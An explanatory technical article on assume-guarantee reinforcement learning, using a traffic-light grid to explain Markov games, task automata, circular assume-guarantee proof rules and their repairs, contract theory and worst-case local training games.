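# Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning for systems of several components

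## What is assume-guarantee reasoning, and why use it in reinforcement learning?

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines proofs about the parts of a large system into a proof that the whole system works. Each smaller proof shows that one part behaves correctly if the parts around it do too. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time. Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning applies it to controllers that learn by trial and error. Each part of the system has its own learner, which is trained separately, and a proof then establishes a property of the whole system.

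One simple test case in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) is a 3 by 3 grid of streets with a traffic light at each of its nine intersections. The aim is to keep the queue behind every light at 20 cars or fewer for the next 100 time steps. Cars that leave one intersection arrive at the next, so the growth of a queue depends only on the two to four adjacent intersections. Each intersection is a *component*, a part of a composed system with its own state, which its neighbours influence. The learner that sets the light is the *agent*.

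### One intersection as a decision problem

If traffic from the neighbouring intersections follows fixed probabilities, one intersection is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (here, the length of the queue and the colour of the light), a set of actions (hold the light or switch it), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the queue formed.

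A *policy* is the rule that selects the agent's action from what the agent observes. It may choose a single action or assign each action a probability. After every step the agent receives a numerical *reward*. For example, a designer might give a reward of 1 for each step on which the queue stays at 20 or below. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the expected sum of all future rewards with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

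*Reinforcement learning* uses experience to find a policy with a high expected return. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the agent estimates, for each pair of state and action, the return it can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Each time it tries the pair, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning doesn't need the transition probabilities, so it suits traffic, where nobody knows them exactly.

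The neighbours do not change state with fixed probabilities, because they have lights and agents of their own. A *Markov game* is an MDP in which the next state depends on the actions of two or more players. Kazemi and colleagues give every component a game with two players. The controller picks the setting of the light, and the "environment" picks the states of the neighbouring components. If each of the centre intersection's four neighbours has ten possible states, its environment has $10^4$ possible moves at every step. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a Markov game with one player for each agent and a single return that adds up the rewards of the whole team.

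### Labels, automata and two kinds of requirement

An agent rarely needs to know the exact length of a neighbour's queue. It can usually rely on a *label*, which is a coarse, observable description of a state. The traffic grid has three labels: fewer than 10 cars, 10 to 20 cars, and more than 20 cars. The agent at the centre knows its own full state and receives one label from each neighbour.

Labels can also be used to state what the system should do. A *task automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads labels one at a time and records progress towards meeting a specification. For the requirement "never more than 20 cars", the machine needs two states, *fine* and *overflowed*, and starts in *fine*. The labels "fewer than 10" and "10 to 20" leave it there, and the label "more than 20" moves it permanently to *overflowed*. The requirement "at some time fewer than 10 cars" also takes two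 states, *waiting* and *cleared*. The machine starts in *waiting*, moves to *cleared* at the first label "fewer than 10", and stays there. This automaton has almost the same structure as the first, but its permanent state means success instead of failure.

Some automata read events instead of labels. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026), the events are completed subgoals, such as a robot pressing a plate that opens a gate.

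"Never more than 20 cars" is a *safety property* because it requires that something bad never happens. Adalat and colleagues define safety properties by their bad prefixes, which are finite stretches of behaviour that no continuation can make satisfy the property, so a violation always shows after finitely many steps. "At some time fewer than 10 cars" is an *eventuality*, which requires that something good happens at some time, with no deadline. A thousand steps of long queues do not violate it, because the queue may still clear later. Eventualities belong to the wider class of liveness properties. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to the study of programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He borrowed them from Petri nets, a model of parallel processes, where they have different meanings.

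Kazemi and colleagues count a specification as met when its automaton reaches an accepting state. This definition suits eventualities, and it also works for safety requirements that have a deadline. Their traffic requirement, for example, lasts only 100 steps, so an automaton that also counts steps can accept once the hundredth has passed without an overflow. The *satisfaction probability* is the probability that a run of the system meets its specification under the given policies. If the reward is 1 on the first entry into the accepting state and 0 at every other step, the expected undiscounted return equals this probability, so a reinforcement learner can pursue the logical requirement by maximizing its return.

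### Why not train all nine lights together?

One could treat the grid as a single MDP with a single central agent. Size is the obvious trouble. With ten states per intersection, the nine together have $10^9$ joint states. If every light has two actions, there are also $2^9 = 512$ joint actions, and Q-learning would keep over $5 \times 10^{11}$ estimates. An agent at the centre that sees its own ten states and one of three labels from each of four neighbours distinguishes $10 \times 3^4 = 810$ situations, and so keeps 1,620 estimates. A corner has 90 situations and the middle of a side 270, which makes 2,250 for all nine agents together. (The states of the task automata come on top in both cases.)

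The growth in these numbers matters more. A 4 by 4 grid has $10^{16}$ joint states, but its largest local problem still has 810 situations because no intersection has more than four neighbours.

People who verify software call this growth state explosion. Grumberg and Long (1994) write that the state space in general grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes. Klukas and Neary use the machine-learning name, the curse of dimensionality. Replacing the table of estimates with a neural network can make it possible to train on a very large state space. It helps less with proofs, because an exhaustive check still has to cover the joint states. A central policy also needs every queue length at every step, and the links between intersections may not be able to carry that information.

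The other trouble appears when nine agents learn side by side and each treats the rest as part of its surroundings. From the point of view of agent $i$, the probability of the next state is an average over what the others do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}).$$

Here $a^i$ is the agent's own action, $a^{-i}$ are the actions of all the other agents, and $\pi^{-i}$ are their policies. The traffic dynamics, $P$, stay the same throughout training, but $P_i$ changes whenever a neighbour updates its policy.

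Suppose that early in training the northern light sends a column of cars to the centre on one step in five. The centre learns that it can keep its east-west traffic moving. Then the northern agent finds a better way to clear its own queue and sends a column on two steps in three. The centre's estimates are now out of date, and when it adjusts, it changes the conditions for the north. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover it, because the proof assumes constant transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues tried this way of training, known as independent Q-learning, on their case studies for comparison, and they name non-stationarity as its defect.

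A *contract* addresses both size and non-stationarity. It pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. For the centre, the assumption might be that no neighbouring queue exceeds 20 cars, and the guarantee that its own queue does not either. The neighbours may keep learning, but as long as they stay within the assumption, the set of behaviours that the centre has to handle stays the same throughout training. The agent can train against that set without knowing which policies its neighbours will end up with. This makes the agent more cautious, because the set also includes behaviour much harder to handle than the real neighbours are likely to produce.

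### The cost of seeing only labels

The 810 situations omit details that affect how the traffic changes. The label "10 to 20 cars" covers eleven queue lengths, and the number of cars that arrive next depends on the actual length. An agent that sees only labels is therefore acting in a *partially observable* MDP, in which different states look the same to it.

The best policy is harder to compute when agents have this limited view than when they have full information. Kazemi and colleagues compare three classes of policy. In the most informed class, each agent sees the full state of every component. In the middle class, it sees its own state and its neighbour's progress through the task automaton, and in the least informed class, it sees only its own state. More information never lowers the best achievable satisfaction probability, since an agent can ignore it. With full state information,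 an algorithm can find the optimal policy in polynomial time. In the other two classes, the problem is undecidable when the horizon is infinite, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. When the number of steps is fixed in advance, the problem is NP-hard, and all known methods for such problems may need exponential time in the worst case.

Kazemi and colleagues credit this theorem to the 2016 journal version of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*. According to the full version of 2013, it is undecidable whether some controller can meet a specification with at least a given probability, even if the controller may have only a finite memory. Even an approximate answer cannot always be computed. For a controller that observes nothing, and so has to fix its sequence of actions in advance,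 suppose it is guaranteed that either some sequence succeeds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, or every sequence succeeds with a probability of at most 1 per cent. No algorithm can always tell which is the case. Chatterjee and colleagues did prove that it is decidable whether a controller with finite memory can succeed with probability exactly 1, but deciding this takes exponential time in the worst case.

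"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of joint states, which is still $10^9$ in the easy case. Undecidability applies to this kind of system in general, and does not rule out finding the best label-based policy for one particular traffic grid. But a general method has to settle for less than the optimum. Kazemi and colleagues find policies with a proven lower bound on the satisfaction probability of the whole system, which they get by assuming the worst about whatever the labels hide.

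### The notation and where it came from

A contract and its component are usually written together as ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, read as "assuming A, component C will guarantee G". *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines the triple for safety properties as true if every system that contains C and satisfies A also satisfies G. For the centre intersection, A is "no neighbouring queue exceeds 20 cars", C is the intersection with its agent's policy, and G is "the queue at the centre does not exceed 20 cars". If a neighbouring queue exceeds 20 cars, the centre queue can do so too without making the triple false. A component that meets its guarantee in any surroundings has the assumption ⊤, which is always true.

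Lecture notes by Hannemann and Bredereke (2004), *Assumption-Commitment-based Reasoning*, trace the idea to Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, who published it in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. The notes illustrate it with an adder, a process that receives one number on each of two channels and sends out their sum. The sums are not always even, but the proof that they are is immediate under the assumption that the surroundings supply only odd numbers. In this early version, the commitment must hold after every message provided the assumption held after all the earlier ones, so the process may break its commitment only after the surroundings have broken the assumption.

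Two years later Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, treated programs that share memory, where one program can change a value while another is using it. Earlier methods proved each finished program correct by itself and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones objected that a failure in this check could overturn work already built on a mistaken assumption. He wanted the specification to include from the start a "rely-condition", which states what the programmer may assume about outside interference, and a "guarantee-condition", which limits the interference the program itself may cause. Pnueli (1985), in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, brought this style of reasoning to temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". According to *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee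 reasoning* (2026), it later became a central tool of model checking, the automatic and exhaustive verification of finite systems.

### A component that does not exist yet

Model checking starts with an existing program C and checks whether ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ is true of it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with only the dynamics of an environment, such as an intersection, and an untrained agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, regard the lack of an existing C as the crucial difficulty in carrying the classical rules over. The triple becomes a target for training, and the task is to find a policy that, given A and G, makes the triple hold, or hold with high probability. This is closer to Jones's work than to model checking, since he also specified programs that nobody had written yet. But his programmer could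 argue for each design step, whereas a learner produces a table of numbers or a neural network with no argument that it is correct.

A failure is also harder to diagnose in reinforcement learning than in model checking. When a model checker rejects a finished program, it can usually produce a run that violates the specification. If training does not reach the guarantee, the agent may have trained too briefly, or it may be that no policy can meet the guarantee under the contract's assumption, and the learning curve alone is not enough to tell which. Even when training succeeds, an agent that learns from samples, without a model of the traffic, can only estimate how often its policy meets the guarantee. One remedy is to compute a *shield* before training, a filter that allows only actions from which safety can still be maintained. The guarantee then holds for any policy the agent learns with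 the shield in place.

The neighbours' policies do not exist yet either. The centre trains on the assumption that the northern queue stays at 20 or below, but the northern agent is still learning, and it trains on the same assumption about the centre's queue.

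## When can components safely rely on one another's promises?

On the traffic grid, the central agent and its northern neighbour rely on each other's promises. On a one-way street, where cars drive only from a western intersection to an eastern one, the reliance runs in one direction. The western agent can keep its queue at 20 cars or fewer whatever happens in the east, and the eastern agent can do the same as long as the western queue stays short. We can therefore prove the western agent's promise first, then use it to prove the eastern agent's.

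### The ordered rule

Let $C_1$ be the western component, $C_2$ the eastern one, and $C_1 \| C_2$ the two running together. The ordered rule has two premises, written above the line, and a conclusion below it:

$$\frac{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1 \| C_2\, \langle G_1 \wedge G_2 \rangle}$$

To prove it, take any system that contains both components. It contains $C_1$, and every system satisfies $\top$, so by the left premise it satisfies $G_1$. It also contains $C_2$ and satisfies $G_1$, so by the right premise it satisfies $G_2$. A third intersection further east may assume $G_1$ and $G_2$, a fourth may assume $G_1$ to $G_3$, and the same argument applies to each in turn. Brorholt and colleagues use such a chain to compute shields for several agents.

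This proof does not involve time, so the guarantees may be safety properties or eventualities. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, point out that the rule treats the two components as a pipeline for the purposes of the proof, even if they exchange messages in both directions. The important condition is that one component can keep its guarantee whatever the other does.

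*Leveraging Weighted Automata in Compositional Reasoning about Concurrent Probabilistic Systems*, by He, Gao and colleagues, gives a variant that replaces $G_1$ with a simplified model of $C_1$ that can do everything $C_1$ can do. If the simplified model and $C_2$ together satisfy the property, so do $C_1$ and $C_2$. $C_1$ can always serve as its own model, but then the check covers the entire system and saves no work. The method helps only when a much smaller model is enough.

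In the two-way grid, no intersection can serve as $C_1$ if a neighbour with an overflowing queue can flood it. The same problem occurs outside traffic. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers need synchronized clocks to agree on which of them belong to the group, and they need that agreement to synchronize their clocks.

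### Why the circular version fails

The obvious rule for such cases lets each component assume the other's guarantee:

$$\frac{\langle G_2 \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle}{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1 \| C_2\, \langle G_1 \wedge G_2 \rangle} \quad \text{(unsound)}$$

A proof uses *circular reasoning* when every component's guarantee relies on another component's guarantee. Logically, "$G_2$ implies $G_1$" and "$G_1$ implies $G_2$" establish only that the two guarantees are both true or both false.

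Contracts can all hold even when every assumption and every guarantee is false. Suppose each of the grid's nine intersections has the contract "if the neighbouring queues never exceed 20 cars, this one doesn't either". If 30 cars start behind each light and enough traffic flows in to keep them there, all nine assumptions are false on every run. The contracts therefore hold vacuously, although every queue stays above 20 cars. Kazemi and colleagues raise this objection to a naïve use of contracts in reinforcement learning.

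In runs of the congested grid, the centre's surroundings never satisfy its assumption, so its contract holds vacuously. A test of the centre by itself, against every behaviour the assumption permits, would include short neighbouring queues, and the 30 cars at the centre would break the contract at step 0. This is a good reason not to judge a trained agent only by how it performs alongside the neighbours it trained with.

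Even when the grid starts clear, the plain implication is not safe to use on whole runs. Suppose the western queue overflows at step 5 and floods the eastern intersection, which overflows at step 6. The western agent's assumption fails at step 6, so it is false for the run as a whole. The implication therefore excuses the western overflow, even though it came first and caused the other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) therefore interprets a contract more strictly. Abadi and Lamport's earlier work used "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M is the guarantee. The 1995 paper instead requires M to remain true at least one step longer than E, much like the commitment in Misra and Chandy's method. Under this rule, the western overflow at step 5 violates the contract.

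### Induction over time

With this stricter meaning, mathematical induction turns the circular argument into a sound one. The proof has two parts:

- At step 0, every guarantee holds.
- For every $t$, if all guarantees have held from step 0 up to step $t$, then each of them holds at step $t+1$.

Suppose that both parts are true and some queue overflows. Then there is a first step at which a queue overflows, and it cannot be step 0. At every earlier step, all the queues were at 20 or below, so by the second part no queue overflows at this step either, which is a contradiction. Abadi and Lamport use the same argument for two processes. Whichever process broke its guarantee first would do so before anything had violated its assumption.

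Kazemi and colleagues take this repair from McMillan's *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking* (1998). In McMillan's formulation, each component must show that it keeps its guarantee at step $t$ if the others kept theirs at all earlier steps. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so each component must keep its guarantee there without assuming anything about the others. The rule therefore doesn't need a separate requirement for step 0. The congested grid doesn't satisfy the rule because it fails at step 0.

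Rushby writes $G_2 \triangleright G_1$ for "at every step, if $G_2$ has held at all earlier steps, $G_1$ holds now". Without an optional helper assumption that he includes, the rule is:

$$\frac{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_2 \triangleright G_1 \rangle \qquad \langle \top \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_1 \triangleright G_2 \rangle}{\langle \top \rangle\, C_1 \| C_2\, \langle \text{always } (G_1 \wedge G_2) \rangle}$$

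Rushby verified the rule with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. His group's first attempt was long and difficult, but the final proof is a short induction on the step number. The rule also explains the dependencies in the Time-Triggered Architecture, where clock synchronization in one round depends on group membership in the round before, which depends on synchronization in the round before that, and so on back to the start.

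A proof may need to assume that the promises held at every step from 0 up to step $t$, not only at step $t$. Suppose that at most three cars join the centre queue per step while the neighbours are clear, and that a light takes one step to change. The agent starts with an empty road, switches to green when it sees 15 cars or more, and holds green, which clears cars faster than they arrive, until the queue is nearly gone. The worst case is 14 cars at a red light. The queue grows to 17, the agent switches, three more cars arrive during the change, and the queue peaks at 20. If the proof could assume only that the queue is at most 20 at step $t$, it would also have to cover 19 cars at a red light, from which the queue can reach 22. The proof would then fail even though the policy is safe. Using the whole history, one can show that this state never occurs. McMillan lists this use of reachable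 states as a difference between his rule and the usual search for conditions that each step preserves.

Each intersection's part of the proof involves only its own history and its neighbours' guarantees, so it stays as small as the local problem. Adalat and colleagues instead certify a set of local obligations at once.

### The one-step delay

The induction works because the neighbours' behaviour at step $t$ affects a component only at step $t+1$. Without this delay, the induction can fail, for example when two components copy each other's output within the same step and each has the contract "if the other's output is always 0, mine is always 0".

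Abadi and Lamport's version of the example has a delay. With outputs $x$ and $y$, it amounts to

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t, \qquad x_0 = y_0 = 0,$$

and both outputs stay at 0 forever. If the components copy at the same instant, the equations become $x_t = y_t$ and $y_t = x_t$. Both outputs at 0 is a solution, but so is both outputs at 1. Each component still meets its contract in any surroundings, since it does output 0 whenever the other does. Yet the composed system has a run in which both outputs are 1 from the beginning. Here the circular rule fails for a safety property even though nobody tested the contracts carelessly. The argument from the earliest failure breaks down because both components fail at the same step, and each can point to the other.

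McMillan's rule allows some same-instant links. He works with circuits, in which a "gate" computes its output from its inputs at the same moment and a "latch" from its inputs one time unit earlier. Suppose $C_2$ keeps its guarantee through step $t$ if $C_1$ has kept its own through step $t-1$, and $C_1$ keeps its guarantee through step $t$ if $C_2$ has kept its own through step $t$. Then $G_2$ holds at step 0, which gives $G_1$ at step 0, then $G_2$ at step 1, then $G_1$ at step 1, and so on. One delayed link in the loop is enough for this induction to work. The rule excludes loops without any delay because the induction would have no starting point.

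Traffic naturally has the delay, because cars take time to drive from one intersection to the next. Kazemi and colleagues' Markov games have it too, because a component's next state depends on the present states of its neighbours. A designer could remove the delay by letting two lights each choose a colour in response to the colour the other takes in the same step.

### Promises without a deadline

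Two robots stand in a corridor, each one step from its own goal. Each enters its goal only after it sees the other robot in the other goal. Both satisfy the contract "if the other robot eventually enters its goal, I eventually enter mine" in any surroundings, but neither ever moves. Rushby gives the same counterexample with two programs, in which one waits for $y = 1$ before it sets $x$ to 1 and the other waits for $x = 1$ before it sets $y$ to 1.

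The delay in this system doesn't help, because the induction needs an earliest step at which a guarantee fails. An eventuality, which only guarantees that something will happen at some point, has no such step. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". The problem matters for learned controllers because "reach the accepting state of the automaton" is an eventuality unless the designer adds a time limit.

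With a time limit, the contract becomes "if the other robot enters by step 10, so do I". A robot that waits for the other can no longer be sure of meeting its contract, because the other may enter at exactly step 10 and the waiting robot would follow at step 11. The only way to be sure is to enter by step 10 whether or not the other has moved, and two robots that both do this both arrive. In general, an eventuality with a deadline is a safety property because any violation shows by the deadline, so the induction covers it. Kazemi and colleagues use a deadline in their heating case study, where every room must reach a temperature between 21 and 22 degrees at some time within 40 steps.

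A deadline changes the requirement. A robot with a one-half chance of entering at each step will eventually get in with probability 1, but the probability that it gets in within ten steps is $1 - 2^{-10}$, or about 99.9 per cent, and it stays below 1 for any finite deadline.

Sometimes one can keep the eventuality and instead find a measure of progress, a quantity that decreases along every chain of waiting and cannot decrease forever. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, did this for Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor start instructions as soon as their inputs are ready instead of in program order. An instruction's inputs may be the results of other instructions. To prove that every instruction's inputs eventually arrive, McMillan has to assume that other instructions eventually produce their results, which they do only if their own inputs arrive.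 This looks just like the two robots, but the producer of a value always enters the processor at least one time unit before its consumer. So for an instruction that enters at time $t$, McMillan only needs to assume that instructions which entered by time $t-1$ eventually finish. Every chain of waiting leads to older and older instructions, and it has to end because there is a first time step.

The proof also assumes that the units allocating access to the hardware treat requests fairly. Under this assumption, McMillan proved that every instruction finishes, for any number of registers and execution units. The model checker completed five small tasks, each with at most 20 state variables, in 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz processor.

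The robots have no such ordering, but a designer could add one. If each robot drew a numbered ticket and waited only for robots with lower numbers, the robot with the lowest number would not have to wait.

If a proof by one of these rules fails, the system may still be correct. Namjoshi and Trefler's earlier paper, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove some true statements about a composed system, typically liveness properties. The paper also gives a circular rule that is sound and complete, and shows how to efficiently convert proofs by that rule into non-circular proofs and back. Circularity in that rule therefore makes proofs easier to find or write but does not make more statements provable.

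### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The rules so far combine contracts that already fit together. Engineers also need to know whether a new component can replace an old one, and what two components jointly require of their environment. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory for such questions. The theory is meant for industry, where, for example, a car maker has to integrate subsystems from suppliers with different design methods. It defines contracts abstractly, with assume-guarantee contracts as one special case. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already built a mathematical model of contracts on behaviours.

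A behaviour here is one complete run, with the values of all variables at all steps. An assumption $A$, a guarantee $G$ and a component $M$ are all sets of behaviours, and two components together have the behaviours in $M_1 \cap M_2$. The component satisfies the contract $(A, G)$ if

$$M \cap A \subseteq G,$$

that is, if all its behaviours that meet the assumption also meet the guarantee. Probability does not enter into this. A policy that lets the queue overflow on one run in a million, in surroundings that meet the assumption, does not satisfy the contract.

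Behaviours outside $A$ do not affect whether a component satisfies the contract, so one can add them all to the guarantee, replacing $G$ with $G \cup \overline{A}$, where $\overline{A}$ is the set of behaviours outside $A$. The formulas below apply to contracts in this form, called saturated contracts.

A contract $(A', G')$ *refines* $(A, G)$ if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

$$A \subseteq A' \quad \text{and} \quad G' \subseteq G.$$

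A contract that guarantees at most 15 cars when the neighbours have at most 25 refines one that sets both limits at 20. Every component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so a team can retrain one agent to the refined contract and keep the proof about the whole grid.

The *composition* of two contracts has the guarantee and the assumption

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{G_1 \cap G_2}.$$

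The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The surroundings must meet both assumptions, but only on behaviours that both guarantees allow, because components that keep their contracts never produce any other behaviour.

Take the one-way street again and add a feeder road that brings cars to the western intersection. The western contract is "if the feeder stays clear, the west stays clear", and the eastern contract is "if the west stays clear, the east stays clear". There are eight kinds of behaviour:

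| Feeder | West | East | In $G$? | In $A$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear | yes | yes |
| clear | clear | congested | no | yes |
| clear | congested | clear | no | yes |
| clear | congested | congested | no | yes |
| congested | clear | clear | yes | no |
| congested | clear | congested | no | yes |
| congested | congested | clear | yes | no |
| congested | congested | congested | yes | no |

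All four rows with a clear feeder are in $A$, so surroundings that keep the feeder clear meet the joint assumption. They need not guarantee anything about the western queue, because the western component already does. Only the top row, in which everything is clear, is in both $A$ and $G$. The composed contract therefore gives the same result as the ordered rule, which is that both intersections stay clear if the feeder does.

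The same formulas show the circularity when two intersections depend on each other. Suppose the promises are "if the east stays clear, the west stays clear" and the reverse. Then $G$ contains the behaviours in which both are clear or both are congested, and $A$ contains those in which at least one is clear. The joint assumption $A$ therefore rules out only the case where both are congested. But only the two intersections determine whether that case occurs, so nothing outside them can ensure that the assumption holds.

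Abadi and Lamport's stricter condition removes it. Each contract now assumes nothing. The western guarantee becomes "the west stays clear at least one step longer than the east, and forever if the east does", and the eastern guarantee is the same with east and west swapped. If either queue ever overflowed, each would have to overflow later than the other, which is impossible, so $G_1 \cap G_2$ contains only the behaviours in which both stay clear forever. Since $A_1$ and $A_2$ contain all behaviours, so does $A$, and the two intersections keep their queues short without any assumption about their surroundings.

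## How is a component trained against the worst neighbour its contract allows?

The composition rules apply to components that already meet their contracts. Kazemi and colleagues train a component to meet its contract while its neighbours still have no policies. They put it in a simulated game against an opponent that controls the neighbours and makes them behave as badly as the contract allows. Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning takes its name from the title of their paper, which first appeared in December 2023 and then at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024.

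### The network and what each agent knows

The system is a graph of components. An arrow from one component to another means the state of the first affects the next state of the second. In a component's Markov game, the opponent therefore picks the states of all components with an arrow into that component. Kazemi and colleagues write out the method for two components that affect each other and state that the proofs carry over to larger networks. In the traffic grid, component 1 can be the centre intersection and component 2 its northern neighbour.

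Each component has its own task automaton, which stays in its accepting state once it gets there. The system has therefore met its specification when every automaton is in its accepting state. For the traffic requirement, the automaton can be a counter from 0 to 100. It goes up by one at each label "fewer than 10" or "10 to 20" and has no transition for "more than 20", so a run that overflows never reaches 100.

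The agent also has a coarse model of each neighbour. This model is a Kripke structure, a graph of labelled states with arrows for the possible moves but no probabilities. It must include everything the real neighbour can do, and it may include more. If only a few cars can join a queue per step, the model of the northern intersection needs no arrow from "fewer than 10" to "more than 20". For the mathematical analysis, Kazemi and colleagues merge this model with the neighbour's task automaton into one machine. The opponent chooses the move whenever the machine has several possible ones.

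The three classes of policy can now be stated exactly. With $S_i$ for the states of component $i$, $Q_i$ for the states of its automaton and $A_i$ for its actions, the centre's policy is one of these functions:

- full state information: $S_1 \times S_2 \to A_1$
- limited communication: $S_1 \times Q_2 \to A_1$
- no communication: $S_1 \to A_1$

In every class, the policy may also depend on the step number, because the best action with 18 cars waiting can be different with one step left than with ninety. The method looks for policies with limited communication, which in the proof use the agent's own state, the states of both automata and the neighbour's current label. In the traffic task, the label carries the useful information. Until some queue overflows, both automata only count steps, so the northern automaton's state gives the centre only the time.

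### One step of the local game

Each time step has three moves. The opponent picks the neighbour's label from those that its automaton and coarse model allow. The agent sees the label and picks an action. Then the opponent picks the neighbour's exact state, which must have the announced label, and the component moves to a random next state according to its own dynamics.

Let $v^1_n(s_1, q_1, q_2)$ be the value of this game to the centre with $n$ steps left, when its own state is $s_1$ and the two automata are in $q_1$ and $q_2$. The value is 1 if both automata have accepted. With no steps left it is 0 in every other case. For longer games, it follows from the values with one step fewer:

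$$v^1_{n+1}(s_1,q_1,q_2)=\min_{\ell}\;\max_{a_1}\;\min_{s_2:\,L_2(s_2)=\ell}\;\sum_{\bar s_1} P_1(\bar s_1 \mid s_1,a_1,s_2)\; v^1_n(\bar s_1,\bar q_1,\bar q_2).$$

Here $\ell$ ranges over the permitted labels, $L_2$ gives the label of a northern state, and a bar marks the state or automaton state after the step. The sum averages over the centre's possible next states. The opponent chooses the label in the outer minimum, the agent chooses its action in the maximum, and the opponent chooses the exact northern state in the inner minimum.

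The order of these operations depends on what the agent can see. The choice of label comes before the agent's action because the agent can respond to it, and the exact state comes afterwards because the agent has to act without knowing it. Suppose that the centre can hold its light or switch it, and that the average in the formula has the following values for five lengths of the northern queue:

| Action | 0 cars | 9 cars | 10 cars | 20 cars | 25 cars |
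|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Switch | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The contract rules out the last column. If the opponent announces "fewer than 10", the agent holds, which guarantees it at least 0.90. If the opponent announces "10 to 20", the agent switches, because switching guarantees at least 0.60 and holding guarantees only 0.40. The opponent therefore announces "10 to 20", and the value of the game is 0.60.

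An agent that could see the exact queue would hold at 10 cars and switch at 20, and would be guaranteed at least 0.75. Without communication, Kazemi and colleagues let the neighbour be anywhere in its state space, so the last column must be considered again. Holding could then yield as little as 0.10 and switching as little as 0.30, so the value is 0.30. They prove in general that their bound with limited communication is at least as good as their bound without any.

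The opponent has more freedom than a real intersection. Its previous choice doesn't restrict its next one within a label, so it can set the northern queue to 20 cars at one step, 10 at the next and 20 again after that. Adding detail to the coarse model would exclude such jumps, but it would also give the learner more situations to distinguish.

Specifications that require something to happen eventually, with no deadline, are a problem for this recursion. Suppose the northern intersection only has to bring its queue below 10 cars at some time. Its automaton stays in *waiting* while the label is "10 to 20", so the opponent may choose that label at every step, and the automaton then never accepts. Since the centre's value counts only runs on which both automata accept, it is 0 for every number of steps and every policy of the centre. Kazemi and colleagues interpret the local value as the worst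 case over neighbour runs that satisfy the neighbour's own specification, but this opponent's run does not satisfy it. The interpretation fits the recursion if the automaton includes a deadline and has no transition for a label that would miss it, since the opponent then has to satisfy the specification in time.

Each component has its own game with its own value. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the product of these values is a lower bound on the probability that the whole system satisfies its specification.

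### From automaton to reward

In this game, the learner's state consists of the component's state and the states of the automata. The learner now receives the reward of 1 the first time both automata are in accepting states at once, so its worst-case expected undiscounted return is the value in the recursion.

With a discount factor below 1, the return is no longer a probability. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 after 100 steps adds only $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, to the return. Discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies in the traffic task, because every successful run earns its reward at the same step. It can change the ranking when the goal is an eventuality, which different runs can satisfy at different steps. For example, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 after ten steps has a discounted value of about 0.81, so it ranks above one that always succeeds but takes fifty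 steps, whose value is about 0.61.

These rewards are also rare. An untrained traffic agent may let the queue overflow in most of its runs and so receive no reward, even for a run that lasted 95 steps. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Perez and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, addresses this with *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards based on the structure of the automaton. In the traffic task, for example, the agent could receive 0.01 for each step without an overflow and lose its total if the queue overflows. A successful run still adds up to 1 and a failed run to 0, so the best policy is unchanged, but the agent now receives a signal at every step.

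### Why the players take turns

In the original Markov games, both players move at the same time. The best policy may then have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who can predict a fixed choice always wins. Kazemi and colleagues want policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, so they replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. For each state $s$ and action $a$, they add an intermediate state $(s,a)$, where the agent has chosen $a$ and the opponent moves next.

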